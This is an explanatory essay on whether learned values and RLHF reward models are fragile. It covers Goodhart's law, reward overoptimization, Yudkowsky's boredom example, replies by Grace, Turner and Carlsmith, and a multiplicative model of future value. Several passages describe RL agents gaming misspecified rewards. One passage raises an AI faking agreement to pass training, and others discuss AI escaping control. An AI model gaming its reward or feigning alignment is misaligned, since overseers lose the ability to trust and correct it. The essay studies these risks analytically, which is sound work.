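# Fragility of value and reward models learned from broad human data

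## The two questions, and how a reward model is trained

Fragility of value is the claim that strongly optimizing slightly wrong values leads to a future of little value. Optimizing here means searching for whatever scores highest on some objective and then bringing it about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, put the claim forward in *Value is Fragile* (2009). The essay's best-known example is a mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition. The claim has since become a standard reason for thinking that advanced AI could be dangerous even if its builders get its goals nearly right.

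The early examples concern goals that somebody writes down. Today's language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, instead get much of their behavior from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge the model's answers, a second neural network learns to predict those judgments, and developers then train the language model to give answers that the second network scores highly. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, say this supplies a "partial encoding of human values". People disagree about how partial the encoding is and whether the missing part matters.

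Two questions are often treated as one. The first is whether most of the value disappears when a strong optimizer pursues goals that leave out one thing people care about. The second is whether models trained on broad human data leave such things out at all. The answer could be yes to one and no to the other. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that omissions can be ruinous under stated conditions. This theorem concerns how much harm an omission can do, not whether a chatbot's training omits anything. Katja Grace takes up the second question in *But exactly how complex and fragile*. She notes that the stock examples involve written-down values that entirely exclude something, and she guesses that values acquired by machine learning would come much closer to human values, though they would still be somewhat off. People can test that guess by measurement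 instead of relying on philosophical argument.

Fragility of value is also confused with complexity of value. The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment research, defines complexity as the thesis that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, which means that no short program could reproduce them. The same page defines fragility as the thesis that losing even a small part of those values could lead to results most people would find unacceptable, just as dialing nine of ten digits correctly does not reach someone 90% similar to your friend. The phone number also shows that something can be fragile without being complex, since ten digits carry very little information and one wrong digit still ruins the call. A novel is complex but not fragile, because it takes a great deal of data to specify and is still readable with a misprint on every page.

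The difference matters for learned models. In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky makes the complexity claim about an AI that has to be complete when its builders finish it, without looking at humans any further. A model trained on a large stock of human writing and judgments does not have that restriction, and may well contain the large amount of data that human values require. Whether its copy of those values is close enough depends on how fragile value is.

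### True utility, proxies and a school test

A utility function assigns a number to each state of the world, higher for better states. True utility is the function that scores a state by everything a person or group cares about. Each of those things, such as happiness or variety, is an attribute. A proxy is the objective somebody optimizes in place of true utility, usually because nobody can write true utility down.

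*Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), by the philosopher Sven Neth, opens with test scores, an everyday proxy for education. In the 1990s, Texas rewarded and sanctioned schools according to their pupils' results on the state's own test. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared those results with results on a national test that carried no such stakes. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the group of pupils, and by 0.13 to 0.15 on the national test.

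Teachers reported spending large amounts of class time on test preparation, which left less of the school day for other activities. But the two tests also differ in content, and Klein and colleagues did not trace the gap to a single cause. Similar gaps exist outside Texas. In *Two Watches*, reardon, Ho and Min (2026) estimate that state tests from 2009 to 2024 overstated progress on the national test by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. They list teaching to the test as one of several explanations.

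This pattern is usually called Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart's original 1975 wording, quoted in *Embedded Agency* (2019), was about statistical regularities that collapse once someone uses them for control. The popular version doesn't specify how much worse the measure becomes. Texan children apparently did read a little better by 1998, but they improved less than the state test suggested. Overoptimization is worse, because the proxy score keeps rising while true utility falls.

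Neth gives a toy example in which that can happen. Let *x* be happiness and *y* beauty, and let true utility be *x* + *y*. Resources are limited, so 2^*x* + 2^*y* can be at most 20, and neither attribute can drop below zero. The best possible world has *x* = *y* ≈ 3.32, for a true utility of about 6.64. Suppose beauty is hard to measure and somebody maximizes happiness alone. The world ends up with *x* ≈ 4.25 and no beauty. If it started at *x* = *y* = 3, true utility has fallen from 6 to about 4.25.

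### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, *r*. In the standard recipe, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nathan Lambert, 2025), developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They have it write two answers to the same prompt and ask a person which is better. They then train the reward model on many such choices, without having to draw up a list of attributes.

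The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

If the two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being picked by a person. If A scores one point higher, its chance is about 73%, and if it scores three points higher, about 95%. The formula allows for disagreement and careless choices because even an answer with a much higher score is sometimes not picked.

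Training adjusts the network so that the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability of the actual choice. It is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when the preferred answer leads by one point, and 1.31 when it trails by one point. Training adjusts the two scores in proportion to one minus the predicted probability of the actual choice, so a pair that the network already ranks correctly by a wide margin has little effect.

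The network is usually a language model that has already been trained. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a project on training reasoning models, started with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which has 72 billion parameters, and added a layer that turns the model's internal state into one number. Training made a single pass over the human preference pairs, because longer training gave no better results. The paper describes the score as a proxy for the quality of an answer.

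Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so adding 100 to every score changes none of the predictions. Pairwise data can therefore identify only those features of a reward model that affect differences in reward, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) points out. If the two answers in every pair were equally honest, the choices would carry no information about how much people care about honesty, however many pairs the developers collected. An attribute could go missing this way without anyone deciding to leave it out. But a network that begins as a language model has already learned from a great deal of human writing, and some regard for honesty might carry over from there, though the comparisons alone can't show whether it did.

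Developers can use the finished score in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This repeats with new prompts. Because the score is, as Lambert puts it, "at best a proxy objective", developers usually hold the language model near its starting point. A common method maximizes the average score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved. The exact solution is to multiply each answer's original probability by exp(*r*/β), where *r* is the answer's score, and then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. The smaller β is, the further the model moves from its starting point toward the highest-scoring answers.

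The alternative, best-of-*n* sampling, does not change the language model's parameters. The model writes *n* answers, and the user receives the one that the reward model scores highest. With *n* = 1 the reward model has no effect. On average, the best of 4 answers lies at the 80th percentile of the model's ordinary answers as the reward model ranks them, and the best of 99 lies at the 99th. Increasing either *n* or 1/β therefore increases optimization strength, which is how far a search or training process moves outcomes from what they would have been without it.

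### How a proxy goes wrong

The happiness proxy in the toy example is a subset proxy, one that leaves out at least one attribute. A maximizer of this proxy gains nothing by putting resources into beauty, so beauty falls to its minimum.

A tradeoff proxy rises with every attribute but weighs them against each other differently from true utility. If somebody maximizes 2*x* + *y*, counting happiness double, under the same limits on happiness and beauty, the optimum moves to about *x* = 3.74 and *y* = 2.74. True utility there is 6.47, out of a possible 6.64. Doubling a weight therefore loses less than 3% of the achievable value, whereas dropping the attribute lost 36%. The size of the loss depends on the shape of the limits, though. In this example each further unit of happiness uses up more resources than the one before, which keeps the optimum away from extremes where one attribute gets everything.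 Where one attribute converts into another at a constant rate, a wrong weight can send everything to one of them.

Some older experiments fit that picture loosely. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested reinforcement-learning agents on nine deliberately faulty objectives in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. Four of the objectives had the right considerations with the wrong weights. Larger networks did worse by the true objective in only one of those four cases, but in four of the other five. In one of the five, an epidemic simulation whose objective left out political cost, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before the public could see much sign of infection. Nine hand-built cases are too few to establish a rule, and one of the seemingly harmless weightings, in the Atari game, lowered the true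 score when the agent trained for long enough.

A proxy can also be accurate in every case its makers checked but wrong in others. In one of their traffic simulations, Pan and colleagues used average speed as a proxy for commute time. In ordinary traffic, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But the larger networks learned to stop the car that was waiting to merge, so that the many cars already on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also lengthened the average commute because the stopped car's passengers were stuck. *Embedded Agency* calls it extremal Goodhart when optimization leaves the range where the proxy and the goal agree.

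For a reward model, the familiar range is the kind of answer that appeared in its training comparisons. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), superficial correlates of quality come to dominate the score outside that range. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes the same problem in best-of-*n* sampling. The learned score is an effective guide when *n* is small, but it fails when *n* is large because the search turns up atypical answers that the training data covered poorly.

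Cross and colleagues give a four-state example in which the effect of optimization strength is easy to compute. Two trains approach a junction with two switches. People value the outcome at 0.9 if both trains go straight, at 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, and at 0 if both turn and crash. An AI's scores match these values, except that it gives the crash 1.0. All four outcomes start equally likely, and the optimizer multiplies each probability by exp(*k* × score) and rescales. This is the solution for reinforcement learning above, with *k* in place of 1/β. The expected human value is 0.50 at *k* = 0 and 0.49 at *k* = 1, a drop that would be easy to miss. At *k* = 10 the crash has a 70% chance, and the expected human value falls to 0.26 and then to below 0.01 by *k* = 50.

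Cross and colleagues prove that, if there are finitely many outcomes and people regard none of them as perfect, a catastrophic scoring can pass any test that tolerates even one wrongly scored outcome. They don't show that training tends to produce such a scoring, which is the disputed claim about real reward models.

For each of the nine cases that follow, the facts to establish are which of these errors occurred (a missing attribute, a wrong weight, or a wrong score on unfamiliar cases), how strong the optimization was, and how much was lost. The size of the loss depends on the baseline, and Neth uses two: the best achievable state and the state before anyone optimized. In the toy example, maximizing happiness alone falls 2.4 short of the best achievable world wherever it starts. Compared with the starting point, it lowers true utility by 1.75 if the world began at *x* = *y* = 3, but raises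 it by 0.25 if the world began at *x* = *y* = 2, where true utility is 4.

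## A future without boredom: Yudkowsky's argument and the replies

*Value is Fragile* argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless a goal system with detailed human morals and metamorals shapes it. "Metamorals" is Yudkowsky's term for, roughly, the standards people use when they change their minds about morals. He was answering cosmopolitan readers, who expect minds with quite different goals to build something interesting anyway and who find it provincial to insist on human values. He says he would happily see a galaxy full of strange beings with pleasures he could not begin to understand, but he thinks it would exist only if somebody wanted it and worked for it.

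Yudkowsky starts from the premise that valuable things come about because some agent values them and acts to create them. Human brains contain the values needed for this, including the cosmopolitan's taste for variety, but most possible minds lack them. A paperclip maximizer, the standard example of an AI with an arbitrary goal, chooses whatever leads to the most paperclips. It would see no mistake in that goal to correct, because it judges everything by the number of paperclips. Once such an agent controls everything, no agent remains that wants to restore the lost values.

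Fragility is the further claim that even a mind with 95% of human values could go badly wrong. Yudkowsky supports it with three thought experiments, each of which removes one thing from an otherwise nearly complete set of human values. Without boredom, the mind finds one highly optimized experience and replays it until the end of time, across all the space it can reach. Without the requirement that feelings refer to something real, it feels that it has made a great discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. Without any value on subjective experience, the result is an unconscious optimizer that makes genuine discoveries that nobody enjoys. Yudkowsky admits that he does not know whether this last mind is possible, since consciousness still confuses him.

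Yudkowsky claims that more than one such loss would be fatal, though not that all of them would be, as if value were partly a product of factors in which a single zero cancels the rest. He gives no test for which losses are fatal. *In Praise of Boredom*, which he wrote earlier the same month, puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of his list, though he calls making one a fool's errand. The later 2009 essay also omits the longer defense, which he says would take up about three quarters of his previous posts, and he asks readers to assume it.

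The mind without boredom optimizes, as hard as possible, a proxy that includes only some of what people value and leaves out variety. How much is lost depends on how much a repeated experience is worth. Yudkowsky described the repeated moment as something people would find very worthwhile if it happened once. Suppose the second occurrence is worth half as much as the first, the third half as much as the second, and so on. Then endless repetition is worth no more than two first occurrences, and nearly all the value the universe could have held is lost. If every occurrence counts in full, the same mind has built something close to the best possible future. The thought experiment therefore works only for people who already discount repetition steeply. Most people probably do, but this is a claim about their intuitions that nobody has measured.

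The telephone number analogy used to define fragility appears in *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), a summary of the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. According to the summary, building a safe AI is more like clearing a threshold than like collecting successive 10% improvements. The analogy illustrates this claim but is not evidence for it. A nearly correct phone number is useless because telephone companies give neighboring numbers to unrelated people. With house numbers, a visitor who has the last digit wrong usually ends up a few doors away. The two sides disagree about whether human values are more like phone numbers or house numbers.

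### Would boredom come back by itself?

Boredom evolved because it is useful, so perhaps any capable mind would have it. A commenter on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, argued that agents often miss their goals by getting stuck in a rut. He said that anything that does science or builds spaceships needs to explore, and that a wide class of agents will work this out without being programmed to. Another commenter pointed to Lévy flights, search paths that mix many short moves with an occasional long one. He said that fruit flies and the coast guard both use them because they are mathematically optimal.

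*In Praise of Boredom* had already answered this. Any agent has to divide its effort between exploring new options and exploiting the best one it knows. An agent that explores only as a means to another goal stops when exploring no longer helps, whereas people keep wanting some novelty for its own sake. Evolution probably gave us this taste because it once led to more offspring, just as it made sex enjoyable, and we still enjoy sex when birth control prevents conception.

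An agent should stop exploring when the expected gain from a search is less than the enjoyment it gives up to search. Suppose it has a million hours left and knows an experience worth 10 units an hour. Searching for a better one takes 100 hours, so the agent gives up 1,000 units. If the search has a 1% chance of finding an experience worth 11 units an hour, the expected gain is about 0.01 × 1 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 units, and the agent should search. Once the easy discoveries run out, a search might have only a 0.1% chance of finding an improvement of 0.1 units an hour. The expected gain is then about 100 units, so the agent stops searching and repeats the best experience it has found for the rest of its time. A longer future would justify a longer search, but if there is a limit to how good an experience can be, the possible gains shrink toward zero.

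The commenter who expected boredom to return gave an example that fits this picture better than it fits his own. He wrote that a gold-mining agent would get bored of unprofitable research but not of digging holes. This kind of boredom would help the agent mine gold, but it would not stop the agent from covering a planet in identical holes.

Another commenter replied more convincingly that exploration stays useful if the environment keeps changing. He compared animals that seem to tolerate monotony, such as spiders, sea urchins and most fish, with animals that suffer from it, such as parrots, dogs and humans. The second group tends to have bigger brains, longer lives and fewer offspring, and to live in more varied conditions, where learning matters more. He argued that if intelligent agents go on competing, they will keep changing one another's surroundings, and only minds that never stop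 learning will stay powerful. The evidence is loose, because he mostly inferred tolerance of boredom from how little an animal moves, and all of these animals belong to one evolutionary tree. He also granted that the argument depends on continued competition, so it doesn't cover a single AI with no rivals, the case Yudkowsky had in mind.

Even a mind that felt boredom might not be bored by the same things as humans. *In Praise of Boredom* points out that nobody tires of breathing or obeying the same laws of physics, but people would tire of playing one level of a video game, even if the pixels changed color. Human boredom applies to things between these extremes, where there is still something to learn. Aliens who counted a slightly different shade as a new experience would never feel bored, but almost their whole civilization would seem to us to be doing the same thing over and over.

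### Deleting a value and getting it slightly wrong

Katja Grace objected in 2019 that leaving out a whole value is a strange mistake for a learning system to make, like drawing a face with no nose. Her objection applies to the three cases in the 2009 essay, but not to the aliens with the finer sense of sameness, because they do have boredom and only draw its boundary in a different place. MIRI describes a similar alien species that shares almost all human values but gets bored much less easily, and spends most of its computing power on one peak experience with small changes of color. A learned model could plausibly make that sort of error by agreeing with people about every repetition in its training data but disagreeing about kinds of repetition that no one had seen before.

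These examples show that a small-looking error can be serious, but not that most small errors are. Elsewhere Yudkowsky makes the general claim too, saying that if you start mutating an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, the value of what an AI builds from it falls off rapidly. This claim matters more than the deletions for the question of learned values, but it has much less support.

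Grace also thinks the fragility argument assumes that an AI takes over quickly and keeps its first set of values forever. If AI systems instead become a growing part of the world while people keep modifying and replacing them, the outcome depends on how fast errors do damage compared with how fast people correct them. A commenter made a similar point using telephone numbers. People make mistakes when they memorize twelve digits at once, but few when they write down each digit as they hear it and can ask the speaker to repeat it. Grace suspects that by the time correction stops, the AI's values could be good enough for a future we would recognize as a wondrous utopia, though perhaps not the best possible one.

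One reply to her is that training keeps errors small only as long as it acts on the AI's real goals. Training would not correct the goals of a system that had learned to fake agreement to get through it, and those goals could be very far from the intended ones. This is a serious but separate worry about whether training instills the values at all, and it would remain even if value were quite robust.

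MIRI did not think that fragility made the problem hopeless. Its 2013 summary recommends an AI that works out what is right by studying people and idealizing how they decide, instead of following a list of good ideas from its programmers. MIRI hoped that two projects that both managed this would get about equally good results, even if one had researchers who were 20% kinder. Its defense against fragility was therefore a form of learning from humans, though far more ambitious than predicting which of two answers a person will prefer.

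### How far away is "slightly" wrong?

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thought that Grace and her commenters were arguing over an incomplete question. In a review of her essay, he described fragility as a measure of how much worse the future gets when the goals of whatever steers it change by some amount. This depends on both the change and how the system acts on its goals. A maximizer takes the highest-scoring action available, while a quantilizer picks at random from, say, the best-scoring 1% of ordinary actions. With the same flawed goals, the maximizer may ruin the future while the quantilizer merely does a mediocre job. The example of the two trains follows the same pattern.

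Turner does accept a version of the 2009 thesis. A future that people would find even decent takes resources, and most other purposes are best served by using those resources for something else. So something has to steer toward what people value, whether humanity, an aligned AI or many people with good tools. This is a fair reading of Yudkowsky's main claim, but it does not support the three deletions, because a mind that lacks only boredom would still steer toward nearly everything people value.

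John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, wanted a question that didn't depend on the behavior of particular AIs, so that researchers could answer it once and reuse the answer for many scenarios. He proposed asking under which measures of distance human value is fragile. Two goals that look close to a person may be far apart in an AI's internal representation, and vice versa. To make this exact, let *U* be true utility and *P* a proxy. Among the states of the world that the optimizer could reach, let *a* be a state that maximizes *U* and *b* a state that maximizes *P*. The loss is *U*(*a*) − *U*(*b*). A measure of distance is safe if a small distance between *U* and *P* guarantees a small loss.

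The largest error is one such measure. Suppose *P* is never off by more than ε in any reachable state. In the worst case, *P* underrates *a* by ε and overrates *b* by ε, so *b* can score higher than *a* on *P* only if *b* is at most 2ε worse. If values range from 0 to 100 and errors are at most 1 point everywhere, a perfect maximizer of *P* loses at most 2 points.

A low average error does not guarantee safety, because a single inflated score, like that of the train crash, barely raises the average when there are many outcomes. The number of changes to a written specification is also an unreliable guide. *Formalizing the fragility of values* notes that putting a minus sign in front of a goal is essentially a one-bit change but produces the worst possible outcome, though it adds that small changes usually have small effects.

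Wentworth also sketched how the direction of an error could matter. Near the best possible state, true utility might look like 100 − 10*x*² − 0.1*y*², where *x* and *y* measure how far the world has moved in two respects. If the state a proxy ranks highest is one unit off in *x*, that lowers true utility by 10 points, while being one unit off in *y* lowers it by only 0.1. Value is therefore fragile to errors in *x* but robust to errors in *y*. He said this toy model has a very long list of problems. One is that it describes only states near the best one, and the 2009 examples end up far from it.

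Turner agreed that this was basically what he had in mind. The two were closer than they first seemed, since limits on which states are reachable can represent part of how an AI behaves. The formula still assumes that the AI takes the maximum, so it doesn't cover quantilizers and other mild optimizers.

The implications for machine learning were harder to settle. Another commenter thought that learning solves the distance problem. He said that simple rules for recognizing objects are very fragile too, and that neural networks recognize objects anyway because they learn what counts as similar. Wentworth answered that a network can predict images well without its measure of similarity matching people's, and that nobody can check the match for values, which are much harder to pin down than trees. The other commenter was predicting what would probably happen, while Wentworth wanted a guarantee.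 He compared the situation to building the world's largest bridge, which an engineer would not do just because earlier bridges had stood up. Predictions of what will probably happen are enough to make progress on the narrower question of what reward models leave out, but not enough for deciding whether to give a system control that no one can take back.

### Two agents and extremal Goodhart

In *Value fragility and AI takeover*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) defines fragility for any two agents, A and B, whose values differ slightly even after both have thought them through. Value is fragile between them if a future intensely optimized for A's values would be worth little by B's. He separates this from the question of whether people with different opinions would agree on reflection. Small differences between final values could be disastrous even if many starting points could lead to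 the same final values.

His definition makes it easy to find exceptions. An agent that wants at least one paperclip to exist would be content in a paperclip maximizer's future, although the maximizer would hate a future with only one. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering may not mind a universe of paperclips or rocks. B can also do well if A spends 1% of all resources on whatever B wants, provided that a small amount gives B nearly everything it cares about. If the value B gets is instead proportional to the resources spent, B gets only about 1% of what it could have had.

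In *An even deeper atheism*, also from 2024, Carlsmith looks for a general argument that small errors in values are ruinous, and the closest he finds is extremal Goodhart. Slightly wrong values and the true ones are correlated across familiar options, but an extreme optimizer searches a vastly larger space, where that correlation breaks down. A top score on the wrong values is then no evidence that an option is good, so the winning option should be worth about as much as one drawn at random. Most people see no value in a random arrangement of matter, so by this argument the future would be worthless.

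Carlsmith does not regard this as airtight, and says its defenders need to explain much more about when and why the correlation fails. The result also depends on how much correlation remains. If the two scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, an option *z* standard deviations above the mean on the proxy is on average ρ*z* standard deviations above the mean on true utility. For an option 5 standard deviations up on the proxy, that means 4.5 if ρ is 0.9 and 0.5 if ρ is 0.1. The search does no better than chance only if ρ = 0. Extremal Goodhart assumes zero correlation in the far reaches of the search, but a proxy that was right about most of what makes a future good could keep some correlation even there. The bound of 2ε also shows that the proxy has to be badly wrong somewhere within reach, not just slightly wrong everywhere.

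Claims of this type also don't specify how much optimization would be dangerous. *Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* distinguishes two possible meanings: that for every misspecified goal there is some amount of optimization that would be dangerous, or that one particular amount would be dangerous for every misspecified goal. The first claim is much weaker, because a nearly correct goal might still be safe at any level of optimization an AI will ever reach.

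### Would people ruin one another's futures?

Extremal Goodhart applies to humans as well as AI. People also differ slightly in what they value, so if small differences are enough to make the future worthless, each of us should expect that outcome from anyone else who gained enough power. Carlsmith has friends who would be fine with endless repetition of the best experience, or with life in an experience machine, which supplies any feeling without the reality behind it. By the standard of the 2009 essay, their ethics would destroy all value, and they would count as paperclip maximizers relative to Yudkowsky. Some commenters on *In Praise of Boredom* held similar views. One saw no reason not to collapse into orgasmium, meaning matter arranged for nothing but pleasure, once people had met their duties to others. Another asked why those who enjoy playing Mario Kart thousands of times should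 get something more complex.

Carlsmith takes the reasoning to an absurd conclusion. Two people who both want to fill the universe with bliss might define bliss slightly differently, and each would then see the other's universe as wasted. Even one person changes a little after reading a book or falling in love, so the only safe ruler would be oneself at this exact moment.

One reply is that humans would converge if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Another is that humans share bodies, genes and a type of brain, and so differ less from each other than an AI would differ from them. That is surely true, but extremal Goodhart gives no threshold for how small a difference has to be. The remaining reply is that value is less fragile than the argument implies. Carlsmith partly leans this way, since he expects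 that a great many humans would create something far better than paperclips even with complete control. He would also give up a lot to get a universe of experience machines instead of one of paperclips, though he doesn't much like the machines.

If he is right about other humans, some differences in values don't lead to total loss even under extreme optimization, and the useful question is how large those differences can get before they do. His only evidence is a hazy attempt to imagine what various people would do with a galaxy, which can't settle the matter, but Yudkowsky's evidence for the opposite view is of the same kind.

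Carlsmith also observes that people have never needed identical values to live together, because no one has had the power to rearrange everything. So part of what sounds like a problem about values is a problem about the balance of power. He does not find this very comforting, because AI could upset the balance, and a world divided among several powerful systems would still go badly for people if all those systems were indifferent to them.

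### Slightly wrong honesty under mild optimization

Developers commonly aim to make chatbots helpful, harmless and honest, and Carlsmith asks what would happen if a chatbot ended up with slightly "wonky" versions of those concepts. Paperclips and human flourishing diverge under even mild optimization, since a civilization that pursues one will produce very little of the other. Two similar notions of honesty, however, recommend the same behavior in almost every ordinary situation, and Carlsmith finds it much less clear how much optimization, and in which contexts, would make them diverge radically. The fragility argument relies on extreme optimization to produce that divergence, so he suspects that some degree of extremity is necessary but leaves open how much.

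Carlsmith returns to the point in a later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He accepts for the sake of argument that optimizing extremely hard for long-term goals that are not exactly right leads to a nearly worthless world. But he argues that developers should not build AIs with such goals, and should aim instead for systems that follow instructions and turn down any chance to escape control. This is a standard for the AI's actions rather than a picture of the ideal future. Such a system can have quite strange motives as long as it behaves safely on the dangerous inputs it actually meets. Similarly, carefully altered pictures can fool image classifiers in ways that would not fool a person, but the classifiers are still reliable enough for much practical work.

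This tolerates more error than a plan to let an AI optimize the whole future, but errors still must not occur in the situations that matter. Carlsmith concedes that the stranger an AI's motives are, the harder it is to predict its behavior on inputs unlike those in its training. He also calls it extremely dangerous to depend on smarter-than-human systems with alien motives to refuse power when they could take it.

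## A future scored as a product of five factors

In his deletions, Yudkowsky treats value roughly as a product, in which one zero makes the total zero, but he never wrote out the multiplication. Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill did so in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organization that studies how the world might handle the arrival of advanced AI. The essay is the fullest recent case that one flaw can remove most of a future's potential value. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how good the future is likely to be if humanity survives but nobody makes a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcome. Their argument doesn't involve an optimizer with a faulty goal.

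In the essay's terms, a best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A near-best future, or eutopia, has at least 90% of that value, and a mostly-great future has at least half. Extinction has a value of 0 and a best feasible future has a value of 1. The value of any other future is the probability *p* at which having that future for certain is exactly as good as a gamble that yields the best feasible future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise.

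It is therefore a strong claim that a pleasant future falls short of mostly great, because it implies that a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction would be better. (Better does not mean permissible. Someone can accept the ranking and still think it wrong to take such a risk with other people's lives.)

Moorhouse and MacAskill test the claim on a future they call common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a summary of the essay, they compare this world with a 10% chance of a best-case future and a 90% chance of extinction. They intuitively strongly prefer the utopia, but conclude that this intuition is wrong.

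### What could be wrong with common-sense utopia

One possible flaw in a future is how it treats digital minds, which may greatly outnumber biological people. If the law treats them as software that humans own, their lives could be much worse than they might have been, even if hardly any of them suffer. Giving them full rights could also go badly, because digital populations could grow fast enough to win most of the votes and decide how society is run. That would be a near-total loss on views that give special importance to human values.

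People could also be mistaken about what makes a life go well. The main theories of wellbeing give similar advice today because health, money and education help on nearly all of them. A civilization that could design new kinds of minds might fill the universe with beings in permanent bliss who have no autonomy and never grow. That may be an excellent use of resources if conscious experience is all that matters, and a society of artists and explorers would then be mostly waste. But if friendship, knowledge and achievement matter in themselves, the blissful world would be the wasteful one. The inhabitants of either world might have no complaints. Moral theories can disagree this much once technology removes practical limits, but these examples don't show how likely future people are to choose wrongly.

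Moorhouse and MacAskill cite factory farming as evidence that serious flaws are common. Tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, and the essay suggests that their suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the last few centuries. If so, one blind spot has already cancelled most of the benefit of progress. This supports the worry that a single flaw can remove most of a future's value, but it doesn't show that the factors multiply, because a large enough negative term can also cancel the gains in a sum.

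### The arithmetic

The toy model scores a future between 0 and 1 on each of *N* factors, which might include happiness, autonomy and diversity, and multiplies the scores to get the future's value. The scores are drawn independently from a uniform distribution. One low score can make the product low even when the average is high. For example, the scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.021. The expected product is 2^−*N*, so each additional factor halves it. With *N* = 5, the mean product is about 0.03, the 75th percentile is 0.034 and the 99.9th percentile is 0.48.

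The example uses 0.48 as the value of a best feasible future, so a mostly-great future has to score 0.24. The share of futures that do so follows from a standard result. The negative logarithm of a uniform score has an exponential distribution, and the sum of five of these has a gamma distribution. Writing *L* for −ln *x*, the chance that the product exceeds *x* is

1 − *x*(1 + *L* + *L*²/2 + *L*³/6 + *L*⁴/24)

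For *x* = 0.24, *L* is about 1.43 and the bracket is about 4.10, so the chance is about 1.5%. The essay's formal definition instead uses the 99.99th percentile, which is about 0.64 in this model. Only about 0.6% of futures reach half of that.

A single bad score is enough to cause most of the failures. Since no score can exceed 1, one score below 0.24 rules out a mostly-great future, and about 75% of futures (1 − 0.76^5) have at least one score that low. Nearly all the rest fail because several scores are mediocre. For instance, five scores of 0.7 multiply to only 0.17.

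Averaging the five scores instead of multiplying them makes a future with four perfect scores and one zero worth 0.8 rather than nothing. About 69% of futures are then mostly great, meaning they reach at least half of the 99.9th percentile. The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the product, falls between these two rules. It ranks futures in the same order as the product, and a single zero still makes a future worth nothing, but 41% of futures are mostly great by this rule.

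| How the five scores combine | Value of four 1s and one 0 | 99.9th percentile | Share of futures reaching half of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0 | 0.48 | 1.5% |
| Fifth root of the product | 0 | 0.86 | 41% |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.87 | 69% |

So even someone who agrees that every factor is essential, and who ranks all futures as the product does, need not accept the 1.5%. That figure also depends on how far apart the futures are in value, which the essay defines using gambles that risk extinction. Take a future that scores 0.5 on every factor. According to the product, which the toy model uses, having this future for certain is only as good as a 7% chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise. According to the fifth root of the product, it is as good as a 58% chance.

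### Why multiply?

The case for multiplying rests mostly on analogies. Individual wealth roughly follows a lognormal distribution, as it would if it were the product of many factors, and people who do well on every factor end up hundreds of times richer than those who do well on most. Similarly, a person with good health, work and relationships but severe depression may have a life closer to the median than to the best. But wealth is a means to other things, so its distribution is weak evidence about how things that matter in themselves combine. Depression also makes it harder to enjoy work and relationships, so it could lower several scores at once, and then even an average would fall a long way.

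The distribution of the scores matters as much as the multiplication. If scores are drawn uniformly at random, a civilization is as likely to get an issue badly wrong as to get it nearly right. Five scores of 0.9 multiply to 0.59, which is better than the model's best feasible future, and five scores of 0.95 multiply to 0.77. But a hundred scores of 0.95 would multiply to only 0.006. An AI that had learned a handful of human values almost correctly could therefore do well even if value were a product, provided it had missed none of them entirely.

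The scores might also rise and fall together, since whatever makes a society wise about one question may help with the others. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* considers the extreme case where all five are always equal. The mean product rises from 1/32 to 1/6, even though no factor's average improves. By the 99.9th-percentile standard, 13% of futures would then be mostly great. MacAskill notes the uncomfortable implication that a single ruler with some chance of getting everything right could be better in expectation than many decision-makers who each get some things right. He calls the idea intriguing but says that the terrible record of centralized power is a reason for great care.

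### Fussy and easygoing views

Moorhouse and MacAskill have a second argument that doesn't depend on the product. They call a moral view fussy if it counts very few of the likely futures as mostly great, say fewer than 1%, and easygoing if it counts a wide range of them. The likely futures are again those in which people try no harder than today to bring about the best outcome. The five-factor model is near the borderline, at 1.5% or 0.6% depending on the percentile.

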